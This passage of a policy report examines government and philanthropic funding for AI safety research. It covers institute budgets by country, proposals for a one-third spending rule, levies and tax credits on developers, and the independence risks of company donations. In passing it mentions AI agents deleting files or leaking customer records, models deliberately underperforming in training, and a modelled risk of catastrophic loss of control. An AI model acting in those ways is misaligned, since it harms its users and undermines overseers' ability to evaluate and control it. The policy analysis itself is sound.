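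Even if Congress passed an authorisation, CAISI's 2027 budget would depend on the appropriations bills. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) reported its version on 15 May. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year had begun, and its members still had to vote on it. The Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for all the departments and agencies the bill covers. Its opening summary lists AI among the fields of research it supports at NIST, NOAA (the weather and oceans agency) and the National Science Foundation, but gives no figure for AI or CAISI.

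CAISI's share will depend on the detailed directions to NIST and on what the two chambers finally agree on. Until then, the $20 million is a proposal, and the last amount Congress approved is "up to $10 million". AISI's £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate Reuters used in October, or eight times that $10 million maximum.

### Money in other countries

Australia's institute has a much smaller budget. The news agency AAP reported that it had A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million in the financial year then under way. Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists A$29.8 million for establishing the institute. The average is about A$7.5 million a year, and spending is due to rise after the first year. AAP compared this with about A$120 million a year for AISI, 16 times as much. At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David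 Pocock asked why Australia was spending so little compared with Britain and Canada. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, defended the institute's ability to protect Australians.

Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, an average of C$10 million a year. Part of that money pays for academic research through CIFAR, which leaves less for government testers.

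Singapore's government has committed over S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030, according to a parliamentary question answered by the country's digital ministry (MDDI, 2026). The programme, as described in the question, covers fundamental research, applied research and the development of talent. Safety research could come under any of these, but most of the money may go to unrelated work. The total is much larger than AISI's £240 million, but the two are not directly comparable because Singapore's covers a much broader range of work.

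Japan's and South Korea's institutes each work inside a larger public body. That body may pay for offices, computers and some of the staff, so even an exact figure for the institute's budget could leave out much of its cost. In the EU, the AI Office's whole budget would overstate spending on research, because it also covers enforcement.

In the table, "proposed" means a sum is in a bill, "announced" means a government has promised it, and "approved" means a legislature has agreed to it. No row is marked "spent", because DSIT's main spending tables do not list AISI separately and grants awarded may still be paying out. Some of the sums overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice.

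| Country | Body or programme | Sum | Years | Instrument | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Foundation Model Taskforce | £100m, only partly for safety | From 2023 | Own budget | Announced |
| UK | AISI | £69m | 2025–26 | Own budget | Approved |
| UK | AISI | £240m, including £60m for 2026–27 | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Own budget | Announced |
| UK | AISI | £120m extra | Not stated | Own budget | Announced |
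| UK | Challenge Fund | £5m | From 2025 | Open grants | Announced |
| UK | Systemic AI Safety Grants | £4m at first, due to rise to £8.5m | From 2024 | Open grants | Announced; 20 grants awarded |
| UK and partners | Alignment Project | £27m, partly from companies and charities | From 2025 | Open grants and computing time | Announced; 60 grants awarded |
| UK | ARIA's machine learning award | £18m | None | Single grant after seed funding | Cancelled |
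| UK | National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Not stated | Own budget | Announced |
| UK | AI Biosecurity Lab, mainly defence using AI | £100m | Not stated | Public funding for a non-profit | Announced |
| UK | AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £200m from OpenAI and Anthropic | Not stated | Company credits, computing, access and support | Announced |
| US | CAISI | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriation | Approved |
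| US | CAISI | $20m a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Authorisation | Proposed |
| US | CAISI | Not settled | Fiscal 2027 | Appropriation | Proposed |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m | Five years from 2024–25 | Own budget and grants | Announced |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m | Four years | Own budget | Announced |
| Singapore | Public AI research of all kinds | Over S$1bn | 2025 to 2030 | Research funding | Announced |

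## How much governments should spend, and who should pay

AISI's £60 million a year is a large budget for a government testing body, but developers spend far more. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much as AISI's yearly budget, about $80 million, in roughly 18 hours. Some researchers want developers and governments to put a fixed share of their research money into safety. Others would tax developers. A third group thinks companies already have good reason to pay for safety, so governments need to cover only what companies neglect.

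### A third of the research budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues set the best-known target: large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that more computing power makes models more capable but won't by itself make them honest or make it clear how they reach their answers. They thought more research had a fair chance of making progress because few people had worked on these problems. Without it, they argued, a careful developer would have to release unsafe systems or fall behind rivals willing to take the risk. They also admitted that technical work might not solve the problems in time.

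The paper describes a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, but does not derive the fraction from any calculation. Its long list of safety research includes robustness, bias, evaluation and defences against AI-enabled attacks, so a company could get some way towards a third by relabelling work it already does to make its products reliable.

The sums would still be very large. R&D World, the trade magazine that published Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026), puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. If the second half is the same:

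$9.74 billion × 2 ÷ 3 ≈ $6.5 billion

$6.5 billion ÷ $80 million ≈ 81

A third of Anthropic's research spending would therefore be about $6.5 billion. That is about 80 times AISI's budget, or about 50 times if AISI's budget rises to £100 million. The true ratio is probably higher, because Anthropic's spending is growing quickly. However, Anthropic already does a good deal of safety research, so the extra money would be less than the full third. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research in 2025. A third of that would be about 17 times AISI's present budget, though this leaves out researchers' pay.

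The same rule would also require governments to spend more. The British government's 2025 Spending Review set aside £2 billion for AI over four years. A third of that would be £167 million a year, compared with the £60 million AISI received. The comparison is rough, since the £2 billion was not purely a research budget and safety researchers will use some of the computers it pays for.

A promise to give safety research a share of resources must also specify the total from which that share is taken. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning systems smarter than people (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). According to Josh You, OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about threefold a year. If its computing power grew as fast, it would be 27 times larger after three years, and a fifth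 of the original amount would be 0.7% of the new total.

A 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would set minimum shares of computing for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. Gan asks where the extra computing for safety should come from, using a model in which a developer starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A one-third rule would give safety a third of the 55% that goes to research, or about 18% of all computing. The additional 13 or so percentage points would have to come from either capability research or serving customers.

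If the computing for safety research comes from customers' share, they get less service now but new models arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, models arrive later. That allows more time for safety research, but it also delays the day when the developer can turn its research computers over to customers. Gan finds that the delay matters less when research already uses most of the computing, because losing a few percentage points barely slows the research. According to one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. In the model, that share is high enough to make taking computing from capability research a smaller loss than taking it from customers.

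Spending early also works better in Gan's model, because safety knowledge reduces every later danger. In one of the best plans Gan tested, safety starts with more than a third of all computing and drops to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. This cuts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control from 75% to 51%. The 75% is a scenario assumption rather than a measurement, so the result is a reason to spend early but can't be used to work out how much to spend.

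### Making developers pay

The case for a levy is that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it. A developer keeps the profit from a more capable model, while hospitals, banks and the public bear much of the damage if something goes wrong. Without government intervention, developers will therefore tend to spend too little on prevention.

A levy could raise useful sums at a low rate. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. If the second half matches it, a levy large enough to cover AISI's whole budget would be:

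$80 million ÷ $32.6 billion ≈ 0.25% of one company's sales

Britain could tax only the sales made there, so it would need to set a higher rate or tax more companies. Another option is a tax on computing chips. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper by asking whether such a tax should fund safety research. But universities and hospitals buy the same chips, so they would need an exemption.

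American legislators have proposed several taxes on AI companies, mainly to help workers. Senator Ron Wyden wants a new excise tax, with some of the revenue going to people displaced by AI, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax companies based partly on their data centres' energy use and invest the proceeds in workers (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has also made a proposal, which *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) describes as a tax to pay for the jobs AI destroys.

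U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* goes furthest. It would tax "systemically important AI activity" and require the largest developers to hand over shares to a public fund. The Next Web (2026) reports that the fund would pay every American a dividend and spend any surplus on healthcare, education and housing. A commission would also use the fund's votes to block company decisions it judged harmful, so the bill has a safety purpose but would pursue it through ownership instead of research. A critic quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* objects that a government can't regulate companies neutrally while it owns part of them.

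None of these plans would raise money mainly for safety research, perhaps because legislators expect voters to care more about jobs. The Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* similarly notes that another senator's plan focuses much less on safety than on other aims.

*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) proposes using the tax system to change how companies spend their own money. Arbel's summary lists tax credits for safety research, credits for consumers who choose safe AI, and penalties for companies that break the rules. Credits can be expensive for what they achieve. Suppose a government refunds 20% of spending on safety research, and a company raises its spending in response from $1 billion to $1.1 billion. The refund is $220 million, so taxpayers pay $2.20 for each extra dollar of research. If the credit covered only the increase and had the same effect, it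 would cost $20 million.

A credit, like a one-third rule, also requires somebody to decide what counts as safety research. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but Gan points out that telling safety research from capability research is much harder. A levy on sales can be collected without making that distinction, but whoever spends the money still has to make it.

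### What companies would pay for anyway

Companies have reasons to pay for safety. Few businesses will buy an agent that deletes files or leaks customer records. The developers also have the models, the specialists and plenty of money. Tully reports that Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. The training experiments that gave the best evidence on alignment all took place inside companies, without public grants. One view is therefore that a government should strengthen companies' own incentives before it spends much itself. Bengio and colleagues support part of this view. They want developers to be legally liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented, partly because liability would give developers more reason to invest in safety.

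The argument turns on additionality, which means that public money buys research nobody would otherwise have done. As a rough guide:

effect of a grant = size of grant × (1 − chance that someone else would have paid)

A £1 million grant for work that a company would probably have funded anyway, with a likelihood of 80%, buys about £200,000 of extra research. The same grant for work with only a 10% chance of other funding buys £900,000. The second project could therefore be worth less than a quarter as much per pound of research and still be nearly as good a use of public money.

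Companies are least likely to pay for checks on their own claims. An outside team that repeats a developer's alignment experiment may fail to reproduce the result, and the developer has little reason to pay for such a check just before a launch. Companies have little reason to fund work that helps rivals as much as themselves, such as a free testing tool, a theory of when models deliberately underperform in training, or a shared record of accidents. They may also be reluctant to fund research that could justify restrictions. A method for proving that a developer had paused a training run would help governments enforce a pause, but few developers would gain from inventing it.

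Harm that appears after release also gets little attention. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the academic papers it covered dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, medicine and finance, or with business liabilities such as invented facts. Only academics were still studying ethics and bias. Lawsuits had already shown that some of these risks could cost companies money, so the finding is evidence against the idea that companies will address them out of self-interest. However, companies may do such work without publishing it.

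### Counting safety research

The most widely quoted measure is from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University. *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO defined the field broadly, including almost anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, and trained a model to find matching articles. The count leaves out unpublished work and articles that appeared only in Chinese. ETO also acknowledges that there is no accepted standard for what counts as AI safety research.

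A later count found a much higher share than ETO's, even though it defined safety more narrowly, excluding fairness and truthfulness. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. ETO's data stop in 2023, before most of the growth, and cover journals of every kind, while the later count covers only conferences where safety has become a popular subject.

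Neither figure measures spending. One paper may take a student a summer, and another may cost several million dollars in computing. Counting papers also understates the work of the companies that matter most. In ETO's almanac of articles from 2019 to 2024, the ten most prolific companies include the German engineering firm Bosch but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that companies can reply that much of their safety work goes into products instead of papers. A blogger tried to measure the companies' own output in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), and a reader objected in the comments that little of their safety work gets published.

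Estimates of spending are even rougher. The figures for philanthropy below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which describes many of its numbers as best guesses.

| Source of money | Rough figure for 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes in the UK, US, Canada and Australia | About $100m | Planned or average yearly budgets, with the US at its $10m ceiling |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $350m | Its own grants and those of donors it advises, on all ways of reducing AI risk |
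| Macroscopic | Up to $100m | AI safety, AI welfare and some other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20m to $40m | Mostly AI, including campaigns for restrictions |
| Coefficient Giving, the largest funder | More than double its 2025 giving | Research, training, policy and other support |
| OpenAI Foundation | Part of a planned $1bn | Safety is one cause among several |
| Companies' own research | Unknown | Depends on each company's definition |

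The Longview figure assumes that the second half of the year matches the first, when Longview's recorded total since 2018 rose from $89 million to $266 million. Some money is also counted twice, because these funders give to one another's projects.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Going by the table, philanthropy may have moved ahead again, but the paper also counted money from ARIA, the US National Science Foundation and the EU, which the table leaves out. Governments also often announce several years' money at once, which makes their funding look unusually high in the year of the announcement.

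All these totals omit a large source of support. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the conference count were connected to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. The other 804 papers probably depended mostly on ordinary university posts and general science grants, which nobody records as safety spending. A minister who wants more safety research could therefore get some of it by changing the priorities of existing research councils.

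### Company money in public programmes

Companies already contribute to the Alignment Project and will supply up to two-thirds of the AI Biosecurity Lab's announced resources, and they benefit from doing so. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) suggests that no company can solve alignment alone, and that methods tested by outsiders build public trust and inform regulation. Even if everyone behaves properly, a donor may also gain an early understanding of useful results and a good reputation with the officials who will decide how to regulate it.

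Who picks the projects matters a good deal. The Alignment Project's review process partly separates donors from decisions about awards. The Cabinet Office has yet to publish details of the Biosecurity Lab's advisory committee, and it did not say in its announcement who will choose the lab's projects.

Cash carries the least risk once paid, because the recipient can spend it on any model, including a rival's, and the donor's main influence is over whether to give again. Credits can expire, and they steer researchers towards the donor's models. A laboratory with £100 million in credits from one company will naturally design its experiments around that company's products. Depending on the terms, the donor may also be able to see what the researchers are asking its models.

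Institutes depend on companies most for access to unreleased models. If a company withdraws a grant, an institute can look for another donor, but it can't get that company's unreleased model from anyone else. A developer can also attach conditions to what researchers publish. If the Biosecurity Lab found that an OpenAI or Anthropic model was dangerous, it would have to criticise a company whose cooperation it might soon need.

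Defenders reply that the research can't happen without companies' models. This is true of pre-deployment testing and most experiments on the newest systems, but much less true of theory, research on how organisations use AI, and work on open-weight models, which are only months behind closed ones in hacking ability. The argument also justifies accepting only access to models from companies, not money. Once a model is on sale, a government can pay the normal price to use it, and even a small institute could afford many tests.

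An organisation with several kinds of income is harder to pressure. Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations but also works for government agencies and AI companies, including Google. It discloses these relationships, which at least lets readers look for bias. Public programmes could likewise publish what each donor gives and on what conditions. They could also take several years' cash in advance, or pool credits from several companies for researchers to choose from.

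A compulsory levy would protect independence better than donations, because a company could not stop paying after an unwelcome finding. Fees from regulated firms already fund Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Philanthropic funding can also depend on an AI company's success. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and will have more to give if the company does well.

### How much more money could do

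Applicants certainly want more. About one in 13 received a grant in the Alignment Project's first round, and at most one in 15 in the Systemic AI Safety Grants. Most rejected applications may have deserved it, so the shortlists are a better guide. Suppose AISI had also funded the 41 shortlisted alignment proposals it turned down, at the average of £450,000, and the 62 systemic ones, at the maximum of £200,000. The extra cost would have been:

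(41 × £450,000) + (62 × £200,000) ≈ £31 million

That is about a quarter of the extra £120 million the government has promised AISI. A larger or regular programme would attract more good proposals over time, especially from people who won't change subject for a single round of funding.

Hiring is slower. If AISI's budget rises by £40 million a year and a technical specialist costs £250,000 a year, including pay, taxes and overheads, the increase would pay for 160 more people. AISI had just over 100 technical staff in the spring of 2026. More than doubling that number in a year would be difficult because companies pay more and experienced testers would have to spend much of their time training newcomers. AISI could instead raise salaries and hire fewer people. The number of candidates is hard to estimate. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* relies on guesses about what share of some organisations'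 staff worked on safety, and a reader questioned why it counted Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

Computing is easier to buy. Runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy cost $168 each, so £10 million would pay for almost 80,000 of them. Computing can also partly replace staff by running AI agents that design and carry out experiments, provided enough people remain to check the results. Money helps least with access to models. A bigger institute could run more tests at once in the week before a launch, but it could not make a developer hand over the model sooner.

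It therefore looks possible to use tens of millions of pounds more a year within two or three years, particularly if much of it goes to universities. A public institute could not sensibly spend anything close to $6.5 billion. Anthropic could come closer to spending that much on safety, because it could move computing power and staff from other research. The one-third proposal makes more sense as a demand on developers than as a budget for a body like AISI.

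### Evidence that would change the answer

Developers could publish their spending on safety, using a common definition and having an auditor check the figures. The case for a levy would be much weaker if the leading companies already put a quarter of their research money into safety, including work that outsiders can use. If they spent only 3%, it would be hard to argue that they had enough reason to fund this research without a levy.

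AISI could also find out what happened to the 41 shortlisted alignment proposals it rejected. If 35 went ahead with other money, its grants probably added little. If only five did, the first round left much useful work unfunded. A lottery among proposals that reviewers rated equally would give better evidence, because the winners and losers would differ only by chance. After two years, independent reviewers could compare the weakest funded projects with the strongest. If the weakest had done nearly as well, a larger budget would be easy to defend.

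These checks would show how much useful research is going unfunded, but they would not settle who ought to pay for it. Someone who thinks developers should bear the cost of the risks they create will want a levy on them even if taxpayers could fund the same research just as easily.
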